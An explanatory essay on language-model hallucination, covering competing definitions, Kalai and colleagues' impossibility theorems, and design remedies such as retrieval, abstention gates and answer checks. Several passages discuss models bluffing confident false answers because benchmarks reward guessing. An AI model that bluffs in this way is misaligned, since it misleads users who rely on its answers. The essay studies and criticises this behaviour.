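# Preventing AI hallucinations by design, and deciding what counts as one

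## What language models do when they hallucinate, and where a design can intervene

A language model is a program that, given a question, produces a likely continuation of the text. The continuation usually reads as an answer and is often correct, but sometimes it is fluent, specific and false. Researchers call this a hallucination, which we can provisionally define as a plausible output containing a false or unsupported claim. A claim here is a single statement that a reader could judge true, false or unknown by itself. The term came from machine translation, and people who use it still disagree about what an output must conflict with to count as a hallucination. *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the user's input, the text the model has already produced, and established knowledge of the world.

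In May 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of one of them, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai. They asked it to give the day and month only if it knew them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January in three attempts. The correct date is in autumn. Kalai's name appears on many research papers, but his birthday presumably appears on very few pages, which makes the question a good example to follow through a system.

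### How a date comes out of a model

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product of steps, where wᵢ is the i-th token:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

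Picking each token, called decoding, usually involves some chance. A setting called temperature controls how far the choice may stray from the most probable token, and *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) recommends low values for factual answers. A low temperature does little to prevent a wrong answer in the birthday example. If the model has spread its probability over most of the calendar, always taking the most probable date only repeats the same guess. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models by taking the most probable token at every step, and the models still answered many questions that had no answer.

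The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it assigns high probability to the next token across a huge collection of text. Brunello puts the collections behind small open models at roughly 2 to 15 trillion tokens, most of them from the web; all of Wikipedia is about 6 billion. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this text is labelled true or false. A model can learn spelling and matching brackets from examples because they follow patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. The model can still learn that a date comes after "was born on", so it can produce a date without having the right one.

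In the second stage, post-training, developers turn the raw text-continuer into an assistant, largely by rewarding responses that human raters prefer. They also teach it to say "I don't know". Post-training reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that pretraining produces errors on rare facts even when the training text contains no falsehoods, and post-training then has to correct those errors.

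It is less clear how much writing one token at a time contributes to hallucination. Brunello describes "snowballing", in which one poor early token commits the model to a bad sentence, which it then completes to stay fluent. Kalai and colleagues think that, statistically, the token-by-token procedure matters no more than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to the distribution of text at all. If they are right, a different kind of generator fitted to the same text would have the same trouble with birthdays. Writing one token at a time also doesn't rule out planning. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing a couplet, had candidate rhymes active internally before it began the second line.

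### Five points where a design can intervene

A model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can state from its weights, without looking anything up. A model can get a birthday wrong even when its weights store the date. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found that missing facts explain fewer errors than one might think. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and asked for the missing piece. To see whether the model could recall the fact in ordinary use, they asked four questions about it. Two of these reversed the order in the passage, for example by naming a club and asking which band played there first when the passage goes from the band to the club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts, yet failed to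 recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer without reasoning first. Letting the models reason first recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

So a model can give a false date because it never learned the right one or because it failed to retrieve it, and the remedies differ. The test favours facts the model has learned, since developers probably give Wikipedia priority in their training text, and an obscure person's birthday may not appear there. Adding the missing date afterwards is not straightforward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) both cite evidence that further training on new facts can increase hallucination, and the 2026 paper specifies that this may affect facts the model had already learned.

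A system can also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant pages and places them in the model's input before it answers. Given Kalai's curriculum vitae, the model would only have to copy from it. It can still copy incorrectly. In one of Brunello's examples, the supplied passage gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres (1,083 ft), and the model answers 1,083 metres. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), models also tend to favour what they learned in training (their parametric knowledge) over information in the prompt. And the page itself can be wrong, or about somebody else. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of one AI agent system in everyday operation, examined four incidents of fabrication. In all four, the model had continued its input fluently, as its training prepared it to do, but the surrounding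 system had supplied bad input, such as error logs saved into a cache or old alerts left in the chat history. Four incidents in one system can't establish how common this is, but they do show that the part needing repair is sometimes the surrounding system rather than the model.

The model then either answers or declines to answer, which researchers call abstention. Anthropic traced this step in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that declining was the default. A set of internal features, normally on, leads the model to say it has too little information, and a "known entity" signal turns that set off for someone like the basketball player Michael Jordan. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" signal for an invented-sounding name, Michael Batkin, the model consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same error happens without intervention when the model recognises a name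 but knows nothing else about the person. This seems likely when a user asks for the unlisted birthday of a researcher with many papers. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported such recognition signals in models that had only been pretrained. The same signals affected refusals in the chat versions, which suggests that post-training repurposed an existing mechanism.

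Nguyen and colleagues found a different order of events in their ten small open models (3 to 14 billion weights). Components that favour answering acted in earlier layers, and components that favour declining acted later, often too weakly to outweigh them. Before a model wrote anything, the researchers took the score of the strongest token that could begin an answer and subtracted the score of the strongest token that could begin an "I don't know". A positive difference means the model is about to answer. This measure separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81 (the chance that it ranks a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one; 0.5 is guessing). The difference was still positive on 27 percent of the unanswerable questions.

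Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a failure of control rather than of knowledge. But an AUROC of 0.81 is far from perfect, and some of that 27 percent may reflect a weak signal rather than one the models failed to use. Better evidence for their view comes from a small add-on classifier that read the activity of the components they had identified. It made the answer-or-decline decision 12.2 percentage points more accurate, so the models did hold information they were not using.

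Even when the model is going to answer, a design can limit what it writes. In constrained decoding, software blocks, at each step, any token that would break a set rule. A rule that requires a day and a month in digits would not have blocked any of DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates, since they all fit that format. A stricter rule could allow only dates that appear in a supplied document. That would exclude invented dates, but the model could still pick the wrong date from the document, such as the day of a conference.

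Finally, a system can check the answer before releasing it. It might compare the date with a database, pass it to a judge model (a language model used to grade another model's output), or ask the original model again. Asking again would have exposed DeepSeek-V3's error, because it gave three different dates in three attempts, but this check would miss a wrong date that a model repeats every time. A checking system should be judged by its escape rate, which is the share of false outputs that pass every check and reach the user.

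### What "architectural" means

Writers on hallucination use the word "architecture" loosely. Brunello uses it for the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, and in particular for its attention mechanism, which weighs the tokens in the input against one another and can lose details over long passages. Cossio's *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts retrieval, calls to outside tools and even fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) as architecture, and reserves "systemic" for things like guardrails. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) uses the term most broadly, for a set of oversight layers around a model that is assumed to err, and describes zero hallucination as a property that "a system enforces".

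A usable definition of design covers changes to the model itself, such as adding a separate memory for facts; changes to how the model generates text, such as blocking tokens; and changes to the system around it, such as adding a search engine or a checker. It excludes fine-tuning that leaves the network's architecture, the decoding method and the surrounding system unchanged.

Simple additions around a model can reduce hallucination without changing the model itself. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combined an instruction to abstain with a gate on the output and tested this on 50 items with three older OpenAI models. The gate alone let through confident fabrications on items with conflicting evidence, at a rate of 70 percent for two of the models. Together, the instruction and the gate reduced hallucination to between 0 and 4 percent overall, though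 two of the models then declined 10 percent of the questions they could have answered. These figures are rough because the test had only 50 items.

*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) reserves the word "prevention" for changes to data and training, and counts repairs to an existing output as mitigation. Under that definition, a gate would not count as prevention. The distinction is useful to someone building a model, but it doesn't matter to a user who never sees the false birthday. For that user, a check before release prevents the hallucination as surely as better data would.

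The main alternative to these designs is to change what training and evaluation reward, without changing the machinery. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guessed birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining. OpenAI illustrates the result with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, so it ranks lower on accuracy. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, a model maximizes its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds t.

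Incentives also affect whether developers adopt an architectural fix. In the 2026 work, Kalai and colleagues added a check to four leading models. The model generates two answers, compares them, and abstains if they disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check lowered plain accuracy on SimpleQA from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer optimizing for plain accuracy would discard it. But when the scoring deducted a point for each error, the check raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52.

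### Two questions that come apart

The question of what prevents hallucinations should not be settled without also deciding what counts as one. If we replaced DeepSeek-V3 with a program that answers "I don't know" to everything, it would never state a false birthday, but it would be useless because it would never state a true one either. OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. That is correct, but it leaves open how many right answers would be lost along with the wrong ones.

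A model that reduces its errors by declining doubtful questions can also lose many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a model that gets 25 percent of its answers wrong and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.71, a typical figure in the studies the paper reviews. To cut errors to 5 percent by declining doubtful questions, the model had to discard 52 percent of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, the top of the range the paper reports for realistic factual questions, it still had to discard about 28 percent of them.

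Yona and colleagues count only confident errors as hallucinations. By their definition, a model that offers 30 September as a guess and flags its doubt has not hallucinated, even if the date is wrong, though it would have under a definition that counts every false statement. A developer could therefore lower a model's hallucination rate just by switching definitions. In retrieval, the rate also depends on the standard used to check answers. If a system faithfully copies a wrong birthday from a web page, its answer is correct when checked against the page but wrong when checked against the birth certificate.

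## Competing definitions of hallucination and what each asks of a designer

The older practice is to check an answer against its source text rather than against the world. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) trace the current use of "hallucination" to a 2019 paper on machine translation by Lee and colleagues, who studied how small changes to an input sentence could lead a system to produce an unrelated translation. It didn't matter whether the translation was true, since a good translation of a false sentence is also false. A designer using this definition has to keep the output tied to the input, and a database of facts wouldn't help with that. The designer can test a system by changing a word or two and checking whether the translation still follows the sentence.

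### How the meaning widened

Researchers on summarization kept the source document as the standard. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues defined a hallucination as anything in a summary that the document doesn't support, even if it is true. If an article about Adam Kalai's research leaves out his birthday and the summary adds the correct date, the date is a hallucination. The obvious fix is to confine the summarizer to what the article contains. Connecting it to an encyclopedia could lead to more hallucinations, because true facts that the article doesn't support would still count.

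A 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which cannot be verified from the source but may be true. The two need different remedies. Software can look for contradictions by comparing the output with the source. For extrinsic hallucinations, the designer has to either delete the statement or look for evidence elsewhere.

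Later papers use these terms differently. Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" for an answer that contradicts the user's prompt. They asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the prompt shows that there is one. Their extrinsic hallucinations contradict the training data or external reality, whereas Ji's only lack support. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) attributes intrinsic hallucinations to internal inconsistency. A developer who reads that a method halves extrinsic hallucinations therefore needs to check which definition the study used.

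As models began answering questions without any document, researchers widened "source" to include general knowledge. Many came to define a hallucination as a fluent statement that is false about the world. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a model names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. Under this definition, anything that makes a model's statements true more often counts as a fix, including better training data, a search engine or a database lookup.

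Other definitions use the training data as the standard. HalluLens, a 2025 benchmark by Bang and colleagues, assesses extrinsic hallucination against a model's training data, and Kalai and colleagues mention a common definition of hallucination as output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. By this standard, a model that repeats a popular myth from the web is not hallucinating, because the myth was in its data. The designer's task is to make recall reliable, and removing the myth is a separate task. Calderon and colleagues found recall unreliable even in models that had stored nearly all the facts.

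*Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and counts some true statements as hallucinations. In what the paper calls a procedural hallucination, everything the model states is true, but the model got there by flawed reasoning or without support in its training data. If DeepSeek-V3 had guessed Kalai's birthday correctly, it would have hallucinated in this sense. This definition has some merit, since nobody should rely on a system that is right by luck. But the paper's formula requires at least one training example to support the statement on its own. A true conclusion that follows only from two documents combined would count as a hallucination, and drawing such conclusions is a large part of what people want from a model.

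These standards give different verdicts on the same sentence. Suppose a system must answer a question about someone's birthday from a document:

| What the system states | Must be supported by the document | Must be true of the world | Must be grounded in training data or prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The right date, learned in training but absent from the document | Hallucination | Acceptable | Acceptable |
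| A wrong date, copied from the document | Acceptable | Hallucination | Acceptable |
| A wrong date, learned from a mistaken web page and absent from the document | Hallucination | Hallucination | Acceptable |
| The right date, by a lucky guess | Hallucination | Acceptable | Hallucination |
| A wrong date, by an unlucky guess | Hallucination | Hallucination | Hallucination |

Agents, which are models that act through tools such as a web browser, added another standard, the actual state of their surroundings. An agent hallucinates if it acts on something that isn't there, such as a missing file. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, describe an agent as maintaining a "belief state", an internal picture of an environment it can only partly observe. They sort hallucinations by where they occur: in reasoning, execution, perception, memorization, or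 communication between agents. Making the agent re-read the page or list the files before it acts would prevent many of these hallucinations. But Lin and colleagues also count plausible plans that are logically flawed, such as those with steps in the wrong order. An agent can make that mistake even with an accurate picture of the page, so under their definition the designer also needs a better planner.

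### The dispute over the word

Some critics object to the word itself. Undark's *ChatGPT Isn't Hallucinating. It's Bullshitting* (2023) finds it in computing work on language processing and image enhancement as early as the 1980s, but objects that a hallucination is a false perception and a language model doesn't perceive anything. United Nations University's *Concern around saying AI hallucinates* makes the same objection and adds that the metaphor slows progress by obscuring the technical fault. Kalai and colleagues concede that the phenomenon "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience" but still use the word. On a linguists' mailing list, in *Slang Sense of "Catfishing"*, Zimmer (2024) quotes a second objection from the linguist Emily Bender, that the term makes light of what can be a serious mental health symptom.

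One alternative is "confabulation", which Beren Millidge proposed for language models in 2023. In psychology, people confabulate when they fill a gap in memory with an invented account, without meaning to deceive. The term fits the birthday case well, but it fits less well when a model misreads a document it was given or has thoroughly learned something false. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) vary the prompt to separate random guesses from persistent misconceptions. They find that many hallucinations are guesses, since the answer changes with the wording. This distinction matters more to a designer than the choice of word, because asking the model again exposes only the guesses.

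In philosophy, "bullshit" is speech produced without regard for whether it is true. According to Müller and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Hicks and colleagues argues that a language model is indifferent to truth, and so isn't misperceiving it. If that is right, true and false answers come from the same indifferent process, and a lower error rate wouldn't fix the problem. A designer would have to add something that responds to evidence, such as a database lookup or a check that blocks unsupported claims. But "indifferent" seems too strong for at least some models. Both Anthropic and Ferrando and colleagues found name-recognition signals that make a model's behaviour depend partly on what it has learned, although these signals can misfire and recognizing a name falls far short of tracking the truth.

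Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object to describing AI systems in human terms at all. They write that such a system cannot "make up" facts and does not make "mistakes", which would rule out "confabulation" and "bullshit" too. In their view, this language oversells the products and hides the people who build and use them. They revive the computer scientist Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint about a programmer who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". He advised calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it implemented understanding. Bender and Inie recommend describing what people use a system to do, often by specifying its input and output. Their June 2026 piece in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 discusses alternative wording. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) argues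 that human analogies such as "hallucination" also narrow the range of methods researchers try.

The word "hallucination" can also mislead engineers about what to repair. In the four incidents that *When Errors Become Narratives* examined, the surrounding software had fed the model bad input. An engineer who hears that "the model hallucinated" will probably start by looking at the model, when the part to repair is a cache. But replacing the word doesn't settle which outputs are faulty. Zimmer mentions "synthesized ungrounded text" as one replacement, and a designer would still have to ask what the text should have been grounded in.

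### Liu and colleagues' unified definition

Liu and colleagues think that replacing the word is unrealistic. They propose a template that each existing definition fills in differently, and it has five parts:

- The reference world, W, is whatever counts as true for the task, such as a document, a database or the current state of a web page. Formally W = (S, H, R), where S is the set of possible states, H the set of possible histories (instructions, dialogue, logs), and R the rules for which combinations of state and history are admissible.
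- The view, V(W, x), is the part of that world available to the model for an input x. For a question answered from memory, the view is empty.
- The conflict policy, P, settles which source wins when sources disagree.
- The claims, C(y), are the individual statements that a user can find in the output y.
- The truth function, T, takes a claim c and returns true, false or unknown, given W and P.

An output hallucinates if at least one of its claims comes out false:

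y hallucinates ⇔ there is a c in C(y) with T(x, c) = false

In the opening example, a model receives the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and is asked where Holmes lives. It answers that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. If W is the passage and P lets nothing override it, the claim that Holmes has no address is false, and the model has hallucinated. The claim that Holmes is fictional is unknown, because the passage doesn't mention it. If W is the real world, both claims are true and the model has not hallucinated. The output is the same in both cases, so no one can judge whether it is a hallucination without first choosing W and P.

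In the agent example, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form, but the only buttons on the page are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". The agent issues a command to click an element called "submit-btn". Here W is the page's underlying code, and P lets the page override the user's instruction. The command implies that "submit-btn" exists, which is false, so the agent has hallucinated. If the agent had read the page correctly but clicked "Cancel" through bad judgment, Liu and colleagues would call that a planning error, while Lin and colleagues' category of reasoning hallucinations could include it.

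The template works well as a checklist for designers. Retrieval, for example, changes V by showing the model more of the world, but leaves W unchanged. In open-ended question answering, W can't be the whole world, so Liu and colleagues recommend a limited, dated source such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. The drawback is that a model will count as hallucinating if it gives a correct answer about something that changed after the snapshot.

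As a definition it has several gaps, the first of which concerns the verdict "unknown". In another of the paper's examples, a model gives the population of Freedonia, a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, as two million. The retrieved document doesn't mention population, so the claim is unknown, and if it were the model's only claim, the output would not count as a hallucination. Yet the model invented the figure, which is the kind of unsupported statement that Maynez and colleagues wanted to catch, and Liu and colleagues say that their definition covers earlier ones. An evaluator can add a rule to W that anything absent from the document is false, but then the output counts as a hallucination only because of that rule. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, explicitly make the opposite choice. Their annotators marked hallucinations in answers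 about photographs and were told to count any factual claim that they couldn't verify from the image.

Liu and colleagues' treatment of bluffing is a more serious problem. They limit their definition to cases where the model's picture of the world is wrong, and exclude "incentive or reward errors", in which a model may know it is uncertain but gives a confident answer because of its training or prompt. Kalai and colleagues treat this as the central case, and compare the model to a student bluffing on a written exam. The exclusion also conflicts with Liu and colleagues' own formula, which depends only on whether the output contains a false claim, not on why. Elsewhere they accept that a model with an excellent internal picture could "still hallucinate by making overconfident statements".

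It seems best to keep the formula and drop the exclusion. An evaluator applying the exclusion to DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays would have to establish whether the model was uncertain when it wrote them, and most benchmarks evaluate only the text. A designer who accepted the exclusion would also have to conclude that teaching a model to stop bluffing does nothing about hallucination, which would be odd because it removes the false birthdays.

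Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves claim extraction to whoever builds the evaluation. An example in Mickus and colleagues' data shows how much this matters. Asked what a black sheep in a photograph is doing, a model answers that it is grazing with its head down. All three annotators marked this as an invention, but one marked four passages, another two, and the third the entire answer. The Holmes example has the same difficulty. The claim that Holmes has "no address" contradicts the passage, but it might not if the extractor keeps the word "real".

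Hedging makes extraction harder still. In Liu and colleagues' framework, "X is likely true" falls outside the definition because it is too vague to judge, while a claim like "X is 70% likely" is definite enough. Mickus and colleagues told annotators not to mark expressions of uncertainty, because these are desirable. Both choices are reasonable, but together with Yona and colleagues' rule that only confident errors count, they leave a loophole, because a developer could eliminate hallucinations by making the model begin every sentence with "probably". Whoever exempts hedged claims also needs to check that the model hedges more often when it is wrong.

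Finally, a single false claim makes the whole output count as a hallucination, whatever its length. If each claim has an independent 2 percent chance of being false, a one-claim answer has a 2 percent chance of counting as a hallucination, and a 50-claim biography has about a 64 percent chance. Kalai and colleagues also count a response with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they note that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination for long answers.

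### Three objections

One of three objections Liu and colleagues answer is that hallucination is really a calibration problem, in which models answer when they should admit doubt. They reply with the example of another web agent, whose representation of a page omits an existing "Submit" button. A well-calibrated agent will report that it is unsure how to proceed, but the task will still fail.

This reply is weaker than it looks because it shows only that calibration isn't enough to make an agent useful, which few people would dispute. Liu and colleagues say that the agent in this story avoids a hallucinated assertion, so the example supports the objection on the narrower question of what prevents hallucination. A better answer is that a calibrated model can still make confident errors. A perfectly calibrated model that is 95 percent sure of each answer will get one in twenty wrong, and a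 user will see those errors as hallucinations.

Liu and colleagues reject the next objection, that retrieval solves the problem. They agree that it helps a great deal when the answer is a fact in some document, but a model can still misread what it retrieves or fail to resolve a conflict between sources, and there may be no document that answers a question such as whether birds could fly if gravity doubled. Their argument is convincing, and Brunello's Eiffel Tower example is a case of such misreading. Kalai and colleagues add that search may not help with miscalculations like the letter count.

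An engineer might object that summarizers, question-answering systems and agents each have their own methods, which improved without an agreed definition. Liu and colleagues reply that a common framework helps to predict which methods will transfer. They say it explains why retrieval greatly reduces hallucination in factual questions but barely helps when a model must predict what a program will do, and why a model can become more faithful in its summaries while becoming less accurate about the world. These explanations are plausible, but Liu and colleagues offer them after the fact and don't test a prediction. An engineer who builds only summarizers already knows to judge the output against the source document, and probably gains little from the framework. It is more useful for a system that combines a user's instructions, retrieved pages, a company database and the model's memory, because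 these will sometimes conflict.

### Whether engineering needs a definition

In the most prominent theoretical work on hallucination, a 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues deliberately avoid settling on a definition. They observe that a response may contain several vague claims, which makes hallucination hard to define and measure, so they "side-step these definitional tangles by analysing an abstract set of errors". They divide a set of plausible texts into errors and valid texts without specifying how to decide which are which. They note that learning theorists similarly study programs that sort photographs of dogs from photographs of cats without deciding how to classify a photograph that contains both.

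This is legitimate for a theorem, because the result holds wherever someone draws the line. It also holds under a rival definition, which counts any ungrounded output as a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no falsehoods, so every factual error is also ungrounded in those data. Some ungrounded outputs are true, such as lucky guesses, but including them can only raise the number of hallucinations above the proven minimum.

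To run an experiment, they have to settle on a definition. Scoring models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA requires an answer key, a rule for what counts as abstaining, and a threshold t for how sure a model should be before it answers. A threshold of 0.75 is equivalent to deducting three points for an error, and 0.9 to deducting nine. They say that the right penalty depends on the use, because an invented expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. Their earlier paper also describes an error that no answer key would catch, because nothing in the question or the answer reveals it. A user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and the model answers about cellphones.

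How a definition classifies "I don't know" also matters to a designer. Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid response. Li and colleagues' general definition counts any response outside a question's set of accepted answers as a hallucination. If that set omits "I don't know", a model that declines to answer has hallucinated, and a design that makes it decline more often makes the problem worse.

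Developers define hallucination through choices like these, whether or not they think of them as definitions. Suppose a team builds a system that answers questions about birthdays from web pages. The team's list of trusted sites is its reference world, and the number of pages it passes to the model sets the view. An instruction to prefer the pages over the model's memory is a conflict policy, though it is incomplete if it doesn't cover pages that disagree with each other. The team also adds a checker that scores how well the pages support each date, from 0 to 1. If a date scores 0.6, the system shows it to the user when the threshold is 0.5 and withholds it when the threshold is 0.7.

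Leaving such choices implicit is most harmful when sources conflict. The output gate that Hintsanen tested failed on items with conflicting evidence, where a system most needs a rule for which source to follow. A team can postpone the choice if its main problem is invented facts, such as DeepSeek-V3's birthdays, because an unsourced false guess is a hallucination by every standard in the table. A check that makes the model abstain when its answers disagree would count as progress under every standard that accepts abstention. Once the system combines documents with what the model learned in training, the same output can be a hallucination by one standard and not by another, so the team can't tell whether a change has helped until it picks a standard.

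The two lines of work have continued in parallel. In an April 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues cited a 2024 paper on the pitfalls of defining hallucination as a reason to avoid defining it. In a June 2026 preprint, Liu and colleagues discussed Kalai and colleagues' earlier paper as an alternative view. Müller and colleagues, also in 2026, shifted attention from the text to its reader. They argue that a false claim a reader notices and discounts is a different event from one the reader acts on, although existing taxonomies label both the same way.

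Their questionnaire asks people how reliable a model's output seemed, on a scale from −1 to +1. The 193 participants gave average scores of 0.34 for factual accuracy, but only 0.18 for being able to verify the sources and 0.09 for presentation free of deception. Nobody checked whether the answers were true, so the scores measure trust rather than error. They do suggest that users want to see where a claim comes from, and a designer could show this by adding citations. Müller and colleagues warn that citations may raise perceived reliability more than actual reliability, because they are easier to display than to verify.

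## What the impossibility theorems rule out

In OpenAI's announcement of their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues call it a misconception that hallucinations are inevitable, since a language model can abstain from answering. But readers often take their work as proof that nobody can engineer hallucination out of language models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* attributes that view to OpenAI, and Illinois Tech library's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* cites the preprint for the statement that hallucinations are inevitable.

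The preprint's impossibility theorem mainly constrains models straight out of pretraining. A separate line of work uses computability theory to reach a much broader conclusion, but it relies on stranger premises.

### Writing valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it

Kalai and colleagues start by turning a language model into a classifier. Imagine a test made of statements, half of them sampled from error-free training text and half picked at random from all plausible errors. The task, which they call "Is-It-Valid", is to tell the two halves apart. A language model can take this test without any extra training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. If the probability is above a threshold, the statement counts as valid. A model that rarely writes errors must give them little probability, so it should do well on the test. Conversely, a model that does badly on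 the test must write errors, provided it is calibrated. Their Theorem 1 puts numbers on this:

err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a text written by the model is an error.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong, when it accepts a text only if its probability exceeds 1/|E|.
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid texts and plausible errors. Their ratio is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know"), which gives about 0.005.
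- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of the training distribution that those texts make up.

The factor of 2 comes from the test's weighting, which gives each error a weight of 1/(2|E|). If the model wrongly accepts an error, it must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the weight. Valid texts that the model wrongly rejects need a different argument. They make up some share of the training text, and a calibrated model gives the same total probability to everything below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of that probability can go to valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to errors.

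Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, while the training distribution always gives the right date. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half the test wrong. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 99.5 percent, and the actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7 percent.

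A model that always says "I don't know" also fails half the test, yet it never errs. The difference is in δ, which is 1 for this model because it puts all its probability on a response that the training distribution never gives to this question. The bound therefore falls below zero. The theorem allows a model to avoid errors by abstaining, but that model no longer matches its training text.

### Rare facts, capitals and spelling

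A model does badly on the test when nothing in its training text separates valid statements from errors. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, where the right answer might as well be a random pick from the possible ones. Their bound uses the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of the N training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. With at least 99 percent probability, any pretraining algorithm that learns from those examples produces a model with

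err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

The share of birthdays that appear only once in the training data estimates how often the model will be asked for a birthday that isn't there at all. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings so far are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of new species. The model may still give the correct answer for the birthdays that appear once.

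The bound is weaker for small collections. With a million examples, the term in N is roughly 0.12, which lowers the guaranteed minimum error rate from 20 percent to under 8 percent, even for a perfectly calibrated model. With a billion examples, the term is only about 0.005. The bound is close to the best possible, since Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that produces a calibrated model with an error rate of about sr.

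The 20 percent figure depends on the assumption that users ask about each fact as often as it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic and expect higher error rates when the assumption fails. But the rate could also be lower if users mostly ask about famous people.

Country capitals appear many times in the training text, so their singleton rate is near zero. The bound therefore doesn't require models to get them wrong, and in practice they rarely do. The bound is also low for spelling, because a model that has learned its patterns can recognize a misspelling it has never seen, which keeps errᵢᵢᵥ low. Comparing numbers is similar. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the forerunner of this work, Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for models to get systematic facts such as 572 < 120,523 wrong. That paper already linked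 hallucination to facts seen once, but its framework didn't include questions or the response "I don't know".

Models are notorious for inventing references to publications, even though most papers appear in many places and their singleton rate should therefore be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. These errors don't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but they mean that rare facts explain only part of the problem.

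Miscounting letters is another error that a better model or an outside tool can remove. According to the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 may miscount the Ds in DEEPSEEK because it receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells the word out first and counts reliably. But no model, whatever its architecture, can work out a birthday that is in neither its training data nor its input.

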